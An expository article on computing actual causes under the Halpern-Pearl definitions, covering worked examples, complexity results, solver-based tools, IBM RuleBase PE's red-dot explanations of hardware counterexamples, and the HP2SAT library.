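# Computing actual causes with SAT, answer-set and model-checking tools

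## What an actual cause is and why finding one is hard to compute

An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. "Smoking causes lung cancer" describes a general tendency, whereas "David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for decades" identifies an actual cause. Courts, accident investigators and engineers who want to know why a program failed mostly deal with particular cases. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a formal definition of actual cause that was precise enough for a computer to apply. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. Researchers call all three versions HP definitions, after Halpern and Pearl.

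Several groups have since written programs that apply one version or another of the definition. Most of these programs translate the question "did this event cause that outcome?" into a problem for an existing general-purpose solver, run the solver and translate its answer back. Using a solver is worthwhile because, although the definition is short, the obvious procedure for applying it takes twice as much computation with each variable added to the model.

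### The but-for test and where it fails

Lawyers have long used a test under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, starts from this test and a well-known counterexample. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. Had she not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw does not count as a cause under the test. Billy's throw does not count either, because the bottle would have broken without it. The test therefore finds that neither throw caused the bottle to break, even though Suzy's rock shattered it.

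Philosophers call this pattern preemption, in which one sufficient event takes effect and prevents another from doing so. In a related pattern, overdetermination, more events occur than the outcome needed. For example, lightning strikes a dry forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. The but-for test again identifies no cause, although neither event preempted the other.

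An obvious repair is to run the test while holding some other fact fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock does not hit, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so Suzy counts as a cause. But if we suppose instead that Suzy does not throw, the same reasoning makes Billy a cause too. A definition therefore has to limit which facts one may hold fixed, and the HP definitions differ in how they set this limit, according to the 2025 conference paper *Reasoning About Actual Causality in Answer Set Programming* by Özcan, Alrajeh and Craven.

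### Causal models and the modified definition

To apply any HP definition, one first writes the story as a causal model, which consists of variables and equations. The exogenous variables get their values from outside the story, and a choice of values for them is called a context. Every other variable has one equation, which gives its value in terms of the other variables. The equations run in one direction only. For example, one can use X = U + Y to compute X from U and Y, but one can't rearrange it to compute Y from X, because changing X does nothing to Y. Models normally contain no loops, so one can solve the equations in order, and every context has exactly one solution. In a binary model, every variable is either 0 or 1.

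An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and ignores its equation. One then recomputes everything that depends on that variable. The theory uses interventions to answer questions such as "what if she had not thrown?"

Write M for the model, u for the context, X for one or more variables with actual values x, and φ for the outcome. The sign ⊨ means "makes true", ¬ means "not", and square brackets contain interventions. Under the modified HP definition, the version of 2015, X = x is an actual cause of φ when three conditions hold:

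- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the suspected cause and the outcome both happened. AC2 is a modified but-for test. It requires that the outcome disappear when the suspected cause is changed and the variables in W, the contingency set, are held at their actual values. When W is empty, AC2 is the plain but-for test used in law, so any single event that passes that test also counts as a cause under the new definition. AC3 requires the cause to be minimal. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

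### The rock-throwing model worked through

The model has five variables besides the context: ST and BT for "Suzy throws" and "Billy throws", SH and BH for "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits", and BS for "the bottle shatters". The context sets ST and BT to 1. The other equations are

SH = ST
BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
BS = SH ∨ BH

where ∧ is "and" and ∨ is "or". The middle equation carries the story's timing, since Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's has not. Solving the equations under various interventions gives these values:

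| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0, with BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0, BT ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suzy's throw is a cause because it meets all three conditions. AC1 holds because she threw and the bottle broke. Changing ST alone does not save the bottle, because Billy's rock then hits it. But BH was actually 0, so it may go into the contingency set, and if BH is held at 0 while ST changes, the bottle stays whole. AC2 therefore holds with W = {BH}. AC3 holds because a single event has no smaller part to check.

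To test Billy's throw, one sets BT to 0 and looks for variables to hold at their actual values. The candidates are ST = 1, SH = 1 and BH = 0. Whichever of these are held fixed, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle shatters. Holding BS itself at 1 doesn't help, because that keeps the bottle shattered, so Billy's throw is not a cause. The two throws together pass AC2, even with an empty contingency set, but they fail AC3 because Suzy's throw passes AC2 on its own.

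Holding BH at 0 does describe an odd world, in which Billy throws perfectly, nothing is in the way and his rock still misses. Halpern defends this by noting that people argue for the verdict by saying that Suzy's rock hit and Billy's did not. The contingency set may contain only facts like these, which really happened, and this restriction is why Suzy's throw counts as a cause and Billy's does not.

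Whether an event counts as a cause depends on the model as well as the story. If the model drops SH and BH and uses BS = ST ∨ BT, the two throws become interchangeable, so the pair is a cause but neither throw is one by itself. A train example that Halpern discusses is more troubling. An engineer flips a switch, the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If one variable records which track the train took, the flip is not a cause of the arrival. If there are separate variables for "went left" and "went right", the flip is a cause, because the train never arrives if we undo the flip while holding "went left" at its actual value of 0. Halpern and Pearl accepted this dependence on the model in their 2005 article, *Causes and Explanations*, and called it a feature of the approach, since it makes people argue about which model is right. It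 also means that a tool's answer can be no better than the choice of variables.

Overdetermination gives a different result from preemption. In Halpern's example, two companies dump pollutant into a river, A 100 kilograms and B 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause. If it takes 50, either company's waste would have been enough, so neither is a cause alone. The cause is the two dumpings together, and each is *part of* a cause. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in the technical sense, so a user who reads "B's dumping is not a cause" should not conclude that B is blameless.

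### The two earlier definitions

Many of the earlier tools use the 2001 or the 2005 version, which differ from the modified one in AC2. Halpern and Pearl (2001) allowed the variables in W to take *any* values, not only their actual ones. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, one can therefore suppose that Billy does not throw. This rule alone would also make Billy's throw a cause, so a second clause adds a restriction. When the suspected cause is returned to its actual value and W is kept at the chosen values, the outcome must still occur, even if any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because if Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and BH is reset to its actual value of 0, the bottle does not break.

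Mark Hopkins and Pearl then found a counterexample to the original definition. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun, so D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. A loads, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of death, because one may suppose that B shoots and C does not. The updated definition of 2005 also requires that the outcome still occur when only *some* of the suppositions about W are applied. If we suppose only that C does not shoot and leave B as he was, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause. As a side effect of this change, causes no longer had to be single events. Halpern (2008) showed this in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, contrary to what he and Pearl had claimed.

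The modified definition needs no second clause because, if W and the suspected cause both keep their actual values, nothing in the model changes and the outcome still occurs. Halpern also proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones. The converse fails, so a tool that uses an older definition can identify more events as causes than one that uses the modified definition on the same model. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned. The antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival under the older definitions, but under the modified one it is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision not to use the poison.

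All three versions give the wrong answer if that story is changed so that the assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is already there. With the poison held fixed, the drinker would die without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though it only cancelled a danger it had created. Halpern's remedy is to add a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. AC1 to AC3 do not include this ranking, so a program that implements only those conditions will return the antidote as a cause. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and he defends this one by how well it handles the standard examples.

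### Degree of responsibility

Causes can matter to different degrees. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) compare two elections with eleven voters, one that Mr G wins 6–5 and one that he wins 11–0. Under the older definitions, every vote for him is a cause of his victory in both elections. Each of those votes is decisive in the 6–5 election, but in the 11–0 election a vote would be decisive only if five other voters switched to his opponent. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern had proposed scoring a cause as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that make it decisive. A vote for Mr G therefore scores 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election.

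*From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) uses the formula that goes with the modified definition, 1/(|W| + |X|), where |X| is the number of variables in the cause and |W| is the size of the smallest contingency set that works. In the landslide, any six votes together form a cause with nothing held fixed, so each again scores 1/6. Suzy's throw scores 1/2 because one variable is changed and another, BH, is held fixed. The older formula counts only variables set to values that differ from their actual values. BH keeps its actual value, so her throw scores 1 under that formula. Comparing scores from two tools is therefore safe only if both use the same formula.

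### What the conditions cost

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. Checking AC1 takes *polynomial time*, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. One solves the equations in order and checks whether the candidate cause and the effect both hold.

AC2 belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can verify in polynomial time. For AC2, the proof is a contingency set and the new values for the suspected cause. Verifying it means solving the equations once more, but finding the right set is hard. AC2 is also *NP-complete*, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

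Halpern's proof turns the question of whether some assignment of 0s and 1s makes a Boolean formula true into a question about causes. For a formula ψ over variables X₁ to Xₙ, the proof uses a causal model in which X₀ copies the context, each of X₁ to Xₙ copies X₀, and Y = X₀ ∧ ψ. The context is 0, so every variable is 0, and the question is whether X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0. Setting X₀ to 1 also sets the other Xs to 1, except those in the contingency set, which stay at 0. Choosing a contingency set is thus the same as choosing an assignment, and Y becomes 1 exactly when that assignment makes ψ true. A program that could always decide AC2 quickly could therefore quickly decide whether any given Boolean formula can be made true.

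Checking AC3, the minimality condition, is co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. A smaller part of a suspected cause that also meets the other conditions for a cause, together with a contingency set, proves that the suspected cause is not minimal. Proving minimality requires ruling out every smaller part with every contingency set.

Deciding whether X = x is a cause under the modified definition requires checking both AC2 and AC3. This problem is complete for D₁ᴾ, the class of problems that combine one NP question with one co-NP question. A textbook example of a D₁ᴾ problem is deciding whether the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network has exactly k people, which requires checking that a group of k exists and that no larger group does. When X = x is a single event, AC3 holds automatically and the problem is only NP-complete.

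The earlier definitions are mostly harder to compute with, because their second clause quantifies over subsets. One has to find a contingency under which the outcome still occurs for *every* way of resetting other variables. Problems of this form, an "exists" followed by a "for all", belong to the class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. As Aleksandrowicz and colleagues recount, the original definition is Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general and NP-complete in binary models. They proved that the updated definition is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for single events and D₂ᴾ-complete for causes of any size, even when every variable is binary. (D₂ᴾ combines a Σ₂ᴾ question with a Π₂ᴾ one, as D₁ᴾ combines an NP question with a co-NP one.) The 2015 revision thus lowered the problem by one level of the hierarchy, and a single call to a solver for NP problems can now settle AC2.

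Each variable outside the suspected cause is either in the contingency set or out of it, so every additional variable doubles the number of sets to try. Ten variables give 1,024 sets, twenty give about a million and thirty give over a billion. Ibrahim and Pretschner mention a model of the 2002 mid-air collision over Germany with 95 factors. If one factor is the suspected cause, the other 94 give about 2 × 10²⁸ sets, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 600 billion years. Under the original definition, each additional binary variable triples the count, because it can be left free, fixed at 0 or fixed at 1.

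Hopkins (2002), in *Strategies for Determining Causes of Events*, searched directly for causes under the original definition. He compared two search methods and gave both of them pruning rules, which skip parts of the search that cannot contain an answer. According to Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, his published results only cover models with fewer than 30 variables. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2005) extended his work on removing irrelevant variables and identified models whose structure makes the problem easier, such as trees and chains of layers.

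### What each kind of solver does

Completeness results describe the worst case. Many formulas that people write in practice are much easier to solve, and solver developers have spent decades exploiting this. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that SAT solvers have improved a thousandfold or more per decade. Halpern's proof turns a formula into a causal model, and a tool does the reverse, turning a causal model into a formula or something similar. Özcan and colleagues name three tasks a tool might then use it for. *Checking* decides whether a given candidate is a cause, *finding* looks for the causes inside a candidate, and *inferring* looks for causes with no candidate given.

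A **SAT solver** takes a Boolean formula and either finds variable values that make it true or proves that none exist. It is well suited to checking AC2, because a formula can describe a world without the outcome, and the solver can then determine whether such a world is possible.

**MaxSAT** adds optional clauses to the compulsory ones. The solver satisfies every compulsory clause and violates as few optional ones as it can. If each optional clause states that one event happened as it actually did, the solver changes as few events as possible, which is close to what minimality requires.

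**Integer linear programming** (ILP) maximizes or minimizes a linear quantity over whole-number variables, subject to linear constraints. Logical formulas can be written as such constraints. For example, if all variables are 0 or 1, y = x₁ ∨ x₂ becomes 0 ≤ 2y − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. The user can choose which linear quantity to optimize, whereas MaxSAT always minimizes the total weight of the violated clauses.

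**Answer-set programming** (ASP) expresses a search problem as logical rules. Some rules derive facts from other facts, and choice rules let the solver include a fact or leave it out. The solver returns stable models, which are sets of facts that obey every rule and contain only facts that the rules support. A program may have one stable model, several or none, and a solver can list them all, which is useful for finding every cause rather than just one.

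A **model checker** tests whether every run of a system that operates over time, such as a circuit or a communication protocol, satisfies a specification. If it finds a run that does not, it returns that run as a counterexample. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* that a counterexample shows that the system violates its specification but gives little understanding of why. The run may be long, and most of what happens in it may be unrelated to the failure, so an engineer still has to work out which values of which signals caused the failure.

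## IBM's RuleBase PE: marking causes on a hardware counterexample

When a hardware design violates its specification, IBM's verification platform RuleBase PE displays the counterexample as a timing diagram, with a row for each signal and a column for each clock cycle, and puts red dots on the signal values that caused the violation. *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) describes the method for finding these values, which adapts the 2001 Halpern–Pearl definition of causality. A journal version followed in 2012.

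### The engineer's question

A logic designer writes the hardware design. A verification engineer writes formulas that the design should satisfy and runs a model checker on them. When a formula fails, the model checker gives her a counterexample. She does not try to debug the design, since that is the designer's job and she probably does not know the design's details. According to an earlier IBM research report, *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009), she looks only at the signals that occur in the formula and scans their rows to find the cycle in which the formula failed and which of its conditions was violated.

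If the formula only requires that a signal called ERROR never rise, the scan is easy unless the trace is very long. It gets harder when the formula relates several signals in different cycles. Engineers write such formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not":

- **X p** ("next"): p holds in the next cycle.
- **G p** ("globally"): p holds in this cycle and in every later one.
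- **F p** ("finally"): p holds in this cycle or in some later one.
- **p U q** ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds in every cycle before that.

Beer and colleagues give an example from a device that handles transactions. START begins a transaction, END finishes it, and some time afterwards STATUS_VALID rises. No new transaction may begin until STATUS_VALID has arrived and READY is on:

G((¬START ∧ ¬STATUS_VALID ∧ END) → X[¬START U (STATUS_VALID ∧ READY)])

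A reader looking for a violation by eye has to find a cycle where END is on and the other two signals are off, then follow three rows forward from there. One of the red dots in the formula's counterexample marks START in cycle 9. Changing that value from 1 to 0 would remove the failure.

### When a signal value counts as a cause

The method treats the trace as a grid of 0s and 1s. Each candidate cause is a pair ⟨s, v⟩, the value of signal v in state s, where a state is one column of the diagram. An intervention flips the value in one cell and leaves every other cell unchanged.

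A counterexample often covers only a few cycles of a circuit that can run forever, so a formula can have one of three values on a finite trace. It is false if every possible continuation violates it, true if every continuation satisfies it, and unknown otherwise. Let k be the first cycle by which the formula is false. The definition uses only cycles 0 to k because, in the authors' experience, the first failure interests users most.

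The definition also needs the notion of a *bottom value*, which is a value that counts against the formula. For a signal that the formula wants to be on, the bottom value is 0. For a signal that occurs under an odd number of negations, it is 1. (The left side of an implication counts as negated.) A pair is *critical* if flipping it changes the verdict from false to true or unknown. A pair ⟨s, v⟩ is then a cause of the first failure if there is a set A of other pairs, all with bottom values, such that

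- the formula is still false after one flips every pair in A, and
- ⟨s, v⟩ is critical on the trace that results.

The set A is the contingency, and it may be empty. For example, the formula G(a ∧ b ∧ c) fails on a trace where all three signals are 0 from the start. Flipping only a in state 0 leaves the formula false, because b and c are still 0, so a is not critical. If A contains b and c in state 0, the formula is still false after those two flips, but a becomes critical. By symmetry, all three values in state 0 are causes and get a dot.

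Some formulas can fail even though no finite prefix shows the failure. For example, if a formula requires p to hold eventually and p never does, the verdict is still unknown after any finite number of cycles. Then k is infinite, and the value of p in every cycle is a cause, because flipping any one of these values would satisfy the formula.

Suppose a condition that should always hold fails in cycle 12 and again in cycle 15. Over the whole trace, the two failures overdetermine the violation, so the but-for test would give the wrong answer. The definition cuts the trace off at the first failure, in cycle 12, so the values there are causes and those in cycle 15 are not. The earlier failure preempts the later one by stipulation, without any equation that represents the order of events.

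### What the exact answer costs

Beer and colleagues show that deciding which pairs are causes is NP-complete, by reduction from the same problem for binary causal models. As with AC2, the hard part is finding the contingency. Four signals over 25 cycles give 100 pairs, and if 40 of them have bottom values, each candidate has 2³⁹ (about 550 billion) possible contingency sets.

According to Meng's *Revisiting Causality of Violations to LTL Formulae in Counterexamples*, a student project report from Imperial College London, the journal version added the condition that the formula must also stay false when only some of the pairs in A are flipped. This corresponds to the change that Halpern and Pearl made in their updated definition. Meng reports that finding all causes under this condition is thought to be Σ₂ᴾ-hard. The condition makes no difference if every signal occurs with only one polarity,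 that is, always negated or never negated. Flipping bottom values can never turn such a formula from true to false, so if it is false after all the flips in A, it is also false after only some of them.

The IBM report sketches how a SAT solver could find the exact set of causes. For each pair, the solver would search for values of all the other cells that make the formula fail with the pair's actual value and hold with the flipped one. RuleBase already contained a SAT solver, Mage. But the report leaves open how to encode the "unknown" verdict, and the team chose a faster approximation because users wait for the dots while the trace viewer opens.

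### The approximation, operator by operator

The algorithm first rewrites the formula so that negations apply only to single signals. For example, p → q becomes ¬p ∨ q. It then works through the formula recursively, starting at cycle 0, and collects dots according to these rules:

| Subformula at cycle i | Dots collected |
|---|---|
| p | the value of p in cycle i, if it is 0 |
| ¬p | the value of p in cycle i, if it is 1 |
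| X ψ | the dots for ψ at cycle i + 1, or none if i is the last cycle |
| ψ ∧ χ | the dots for ψ and the dots for χ |
| ψ ∨ χ | the dots for both if both fail, otherwise none |
| G ψ | the dots for ψ at i if ψ fails there, otherwise the dots for G ψ at i + 1 |
| ψ U χ, both failing at i | the dots for ψ and for χ at i |
| ψ U χ, only χ failing at i | the dots for χ at i, plus those for ψ U χ at i + 1 if it fails there too |

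A subformula counts as failing exactly when it has at least one dot, so the algorithm finds the dots and evaluates the formula in the same pass.

For "and", only the parts that fail contribute dots. For "or", one true part makes the whole true, so the values in the other part don't matter. The rule for G moves forward to the first cycle in which ψ fails, takes the dots from there and stops, so later failures stay unmarked.

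The rules for "until" cover the two ways ψ U χ can fail at a given cycle. If neither ψ nor χ holds, the wait for χ has already failed. Correcting either one might have helped, so both get dots. If ψ holds and χ does not, the wait continues. The formula could have held because χ was true in this cycle or because the rest of the wait succeeded, so both places get dots. In the last cycle, no later cycles remain, so only χ gets dots. If the wait succeeds from the next cycle on, the formula holds and there are no dots. F χ needs no rule of its own because it is the same as "true U χ".

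A counterexample to a formula such as F p has to represent an infinite run, so the model checker marks a loop, a stretch of the trace that repeats forever. Before applying the rules, the algorithm writes out n + 1 copies of the loop, where n is the length of the formula. Afterwards, it can move the dots back to the first copy.

The algorithm evaluates each subformula at most once per cycle, so its time complexity is linear in the length of the formula and in the length of the trace.

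### A short trace worked by hand

Meng takes an example from the work of Beer and colleagues in which a controller receives requests on two lines and must acknowledge any request in the next cycle. The specification is G((req1 ∨ req2) → X ack), which the algorithm rewrites as G((¬req1 ∧ ¬req2) ∨ X ack). The trace has four cycles:

| Signal | Cycle 0 | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
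| req1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| req2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In cycle 0, req1 is on, so the left half of the "or" fails. The right half holds because ack is on in cycle 1. One true half is enough, so there are no dots and the rule for G moves on to cycle 1. There is no request in that cycle, so the left half holds. In cycle 2, both halves fail. The left half fails because both requests are on, which puts dots on req1 and req2 in cycle 2. The right half fails because ack is off in cycle 3, which puts a dot on ack in that cycle. The rule for G then stops.

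The definition gives the same answer. Flipping ack in cycle 3 changes the verdict from false to unknown without any contingency. Flipping req1 in cycle 2 does not change the verdict by itself, since req2 still requires an acknowledgement, but req1 becomes critical if A contains req2. Likewise, req2 becomes critical if A contains req1.

Meng objects that three identical dots hide a difference. An acknowledgement in cycle 3 would alone have prevented this failure, but removing one request would not have. The modified HP definition preserves this difference. No equation connects one cell with another, so holding cells at their actual values has no effect, and the definition gives two causes, the missing acknowledgement and the pair of requests together. An engineer who reads each dot as a but-for cause would therefore be wrong about the requests.

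Meng wrote a program that returns causes as groups of this kind, up to a size limit that the user sets. He reimplemented the red-dot algorithm for comparison because he found no openly available version. On 150 counterexamples from 26 faulty specifications, the two methods found the same causes in three of six case studies and differed in places in the other three. These traces averaged only two states, so they are weak evidence about hardware traces with hundreds of cycles. Meng claims that his procedure finds every cause up to the size limit, but it can miss some because, once it finds a cause, it drops the values in that cause from all larger candidates. For example, if all signals are 0 and the formula is a ∧ (b ∨ (c ∧ d)), it finds the group {a, b} and then misses {a, c, d}.

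### Where the approximation and the definition disagree

The approximation never misses a cause. Beer and colleagues prove this by representing the evaluation of the formula as a graph of "and" and "or" nodes, with the signal values at the bottom and the result at the top. Every cause corresponds to a bottom value with a path to the top on which every node is false. The algorithm collects exactly the values that have such a path, but some of them are not causes, so it can mark too many values with dots.

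The paper's example of the algorithm marking a value that isn't a cause is the formula a U (b U c), on a trace where a is on only in cycle 0 and b and c are always off. The formula is false by cycle 1. The algorithm puts five dots on the trace, marking b and c in cycle 0 and all three signals in cycle 1. Under the definition, all of these are causes except b in cycle 0.

Turning b on in cycle 0 would make b U c true in that cycle only if b U c were also true in cycle 1. But a is on in cycle 0, so if b U c were true in cycle 1, the whole formula would already hold with b off in cycle 0. Therefore b in cycle 0 makes no difference under any contingency. The algorithm misses this because it examines b U c separately in each cycle and does not check whether its being true in cycle 1 would already satisfy the whole formula.

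The conclusion that b is not a cause depends on the rule that A may contain only bottom values. Without this rule, a contingency could turn a off in cycle 0 and c on in cycle 1. The formula would still be false, and turning b on in cycle 0 would then make it true, so b would be a cause. The definition in the earlier IBM report lacked this restriction, so the report's claim that b is not a cause does not follow from its own definition. The conference paper corrects the mistake by adding the restriction.

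The algorithm errs toward marking extra dots on the timing diagram. An extra dot makes the reader glance at an irrelevant value, which is less harmful than a missing dot that could hide the failure.

### Experiments and use at IBM

Beer and colleagues ran the algorithm on three formulas based on real specifications. In each case they report that the dots matched the exact set of causes. They also timed it on longer traces for the same formulas:

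| Formula | Displayed trace | 1,000 cycles | 5,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| a condition on six signals that must always hold | under 1 s | under 2 s | under 2 s |
| G(P1_ACTIVE → F P2_ACTIVE) | under 1 s | under 2 s | 20 s |
| the START and STATUS_VALID formula | under 1 s | 70 s | not reported |

The first formula was about handling over-long data frames. The trace continued past the failure because the model checker that produced it extended its search 20 cycles at a time. The dots marked cycle 12, where the condition first failed, and, as intended, did not mark a second failure at cycle 15.

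The paper calls the running time negligible, which is fair for the short traces but not for a 70-second wait for a diagram. The times also grow faster than the linear bound suggests. For the second formula, a trace five times as long took at least ten times as long to process. Both slow formulas contain an "until" or a "finally", but the paper does not explain the slowdown.

Three formulas are also a small sample for judging accuracy. The 2009 paper claims accurate results for the majority of real-life examples. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, makes the stronger claim that the approximation agrees with the exact set on all but contrived examples. Neither paper gives a count that would support it. Commercial releases of RuleBase PE used an older variant of the algorithm than the one in the 2009 paper.

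The evidence that engineers used the dots is informal, but it is better than the evidence on accuracy. RuleBase PE computed the dots automatically for every counterexample. According to the 2009 paper, users said that the dots were helpful and important and that they relied on them. The IBM report adds that the dots stayed on the trace when the engineer attached it to a bug report, and that the designer used them as a starting point for debugging. The platform also showed them on *witness traces*, which are example runs for formulas that pass. Seven years later Chockler, one of the method's authors, wrote that the platform's users used the tool extensively. All of this comes from the people who built the feature, and they published no measurement of how much time it saved.

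Beer and colleagues compare the dots with another debugging aid, the *minimal unsatisfiable core*, which is a set of contradictory constraints that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. For G(a ∧ b ∧ c) with all signals off, there are three cores, one for each signal, so an engineer who sees only one core learns a third of what went wrong. Computing all the cores and merging them would give a complete explanation, but this is harder than finding the causes directly and can mix later failures with the first. Beer and colleagues conjecture that the merged cores equal the set of causes whenever the trace is the shortest that shows the failure.

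### What the dots leave unexplained

The red dots explain why the formula is false on the trace, but not why the circuit produced that trace. In the request example, suppose a faulty latch drops the acknowledgement whenever both requests arrive together. The dots would still be on req1, req2 and ack. The latch would get none because it does not occur in the formula, even though it is the part the designer has to fix.

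This limit follows from the method's causal model, whose only equations compute the formula's verdict from the cells of the grid. The model leaves out the circuit's own equations, which determine how a signal depends on other signals in earlier cycles. Flipping a request in cycle 2 therefore leaves the acknowledgement in cycle 3 unchanged, even if the real circuit would have responded differently. The flipped trace may be one the circuit could never produce. Chockler notes that applications of causality to formal verification typically leave out equations between the internal variables. Representing the order of events requires auxiliary variables, like SH and BH in the rock-throwing model.

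Beer and colleagues deliberately left the circuit out of the analysis. Before looking for the fault in the design, an engineer needs to know when and how the formula failed, and the trace and the formula are enough to work that out. Because the method uses nothing else, it is unaffected by the size of the design, which can be far larger than any trace, and it works with every model checker. Earlier methods for locating bugs depended on the internals of one kind of checking engine, but RuleBase PE let users choose among several. The same program can also put dots on traces from ordinary simulation.

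Meng defends the omission on different grounds, arguing that the trace is the only information about the faulty behaviour and gives no reason to think that one value depends on another. That holds for someone who has only the trace, but in hardware verification the model checker has just searched the full design, so the dependencies are available and the method discards them. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, a later work on counterexamples, argues instead that a contingency in a system of this kind has to modify the system itself.

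### Coverage and refinement by responsibility

Engineers also have reason to ask about causes when a specification passes. A design can satisfy a formula because the formula is too weak, so verification tools run further checks after a success, one of which measures *coverage*. The tool flips the value of a signal in one state of the design and tests whether the formula still holds. If the formula fails, its truth depended on that value, and the state counts as covered.

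This is the but-for test, and it fails under overdetermination in the same way. In Chockler's example, one request is followed by three grants, and the specification is G(req → F grant), which requires every request to eventually receive a grant. Removing any single grant leaves two others, so none of the three counts as covered. Under the HP definition, each grant is a cause of the formula's success, because removing it makes the formula fail once the other two are removed. This contingency takes two changes, so each grant has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. The engineer learns that the grants matter and that the design has some redundancy, whereas the ordinary check would suggest that the specification doesn't cover them.

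A related check detects *vacuity*, which occurs when part of a formula plays no role in its success. Engineers at IBM found that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. But the standard check can also flag a formula when nothing is wrong. If the specification is G(p ∨ q) and both signals are always on, the check flags both p and q, since either one could be dropped without changing the result. Under a contingency that turns p off, the result depends on q, and under one that turns q off, it depends on p, so both play a role.

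According to Chockler, computing exact degrees of responsibility is infeasible for all but very small systems. The task becomes manageable for real systems if the tool reports only causes whose degree of responsibility is above a chosen threshold. A high threshold limits the search to small contingencies, and there are far fewer of these to try than large ones.

Responsibility has a different use in *symbolic trajectory evaluation*, a method for verifying large circuits. To keep the computation small, the method starts with most points in the circuit marked "unknown". If the output is also unknown, someone has to choose which of these points to assign variables instead. Too many variables can make the computation too large, and choosing well by hand requires close knowledge of the circuit. In 2008 Chockler, Orna Grumberg and Avi Yadgar automated the choice by estimating each point's degree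 of responsibility for the output value and assigning variables to the points with the highest degree first. They built this into Intel's verification framework, where, according to Chockler's survey, it gave better results than choosing the points by hand.

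## HP2SAT: checking a suspected cause with a SAT solver

IBM's red dots are quick to compute because their causal model has no equations between signals. Software failures can rarely be modeled this way, since one component's error usually changes what the next component does. In 2019 Amjad Ibrahim, Simon Rehwald and Alexander Pretschner of the Technical University of Munich published HP2SAT, a Java library that accepts any equations as long as every variable is binary and the model has no loops. Given a model, a context, an outcome and a suspected cause, it checks whether the cause meets conditions AC1, AC2 and AC3 of the modified HP definition. Ibrahim and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of that definition. Hopkins's search programs were equally general but used the original HP definition.

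### Finding causes after a failure

Programmers build large systems by connecting smaller ones through programming interfaces. An interface normally lists the functions other programs may call and the types of data they accept, but not the rules for using them. For example, a program may have to initialize a collection of data before reading it, and this rule often appears only in a code comment. Researchers have long recommended *contracts*, which state what must hold before and after each call, but most interfaces still lack them.

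Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even good contracts would not solve the problem. Every description of an interface leaves some behaviour unspecified, and even the code usually leaves out time and memory use. The developer of one system therefore cannot foresee every way another system will use it. Some failures will appear only in operation, and someone will then have to find the cause to repair the fault and assign blame.

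They call a system *accountable* if it can help answer such questions. An accountable system has to keep evidence, usually logs, and needs a procedure for reasoning from that evidence to causes. HP2SAT could serve as that procedure. The logs can supply the context, but not the equations. For those, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2019), in their slides *Efficient Computation of Actual HP Causality for Accountability*, suggest reusing models that engineers have already made for other kinds of analysis. Their test models include an attack tree, which shows the ways an attacker could reach a goal, and two fault trees, which show how small failures combine into a large one. They also concede that causal models are necessarily incomplete.

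The standard method for analysing fault trees computes *minimal cut sets*, which are smallest sets of events that together bring about the failure. Ibrahim and Pretschner point out that a cut set only has to be sufficient for the failure, and that the method doesn't check whether the failure would still have happened without it. In the rock-throwing story, Suzy's throw is one minimal cut set and Billy's is another, because either throw would break the bottle. Cut sets help a designer see what could go wrong, but an investigator needs the counterfactual test in AC2 to find out which throw broke the bottle.

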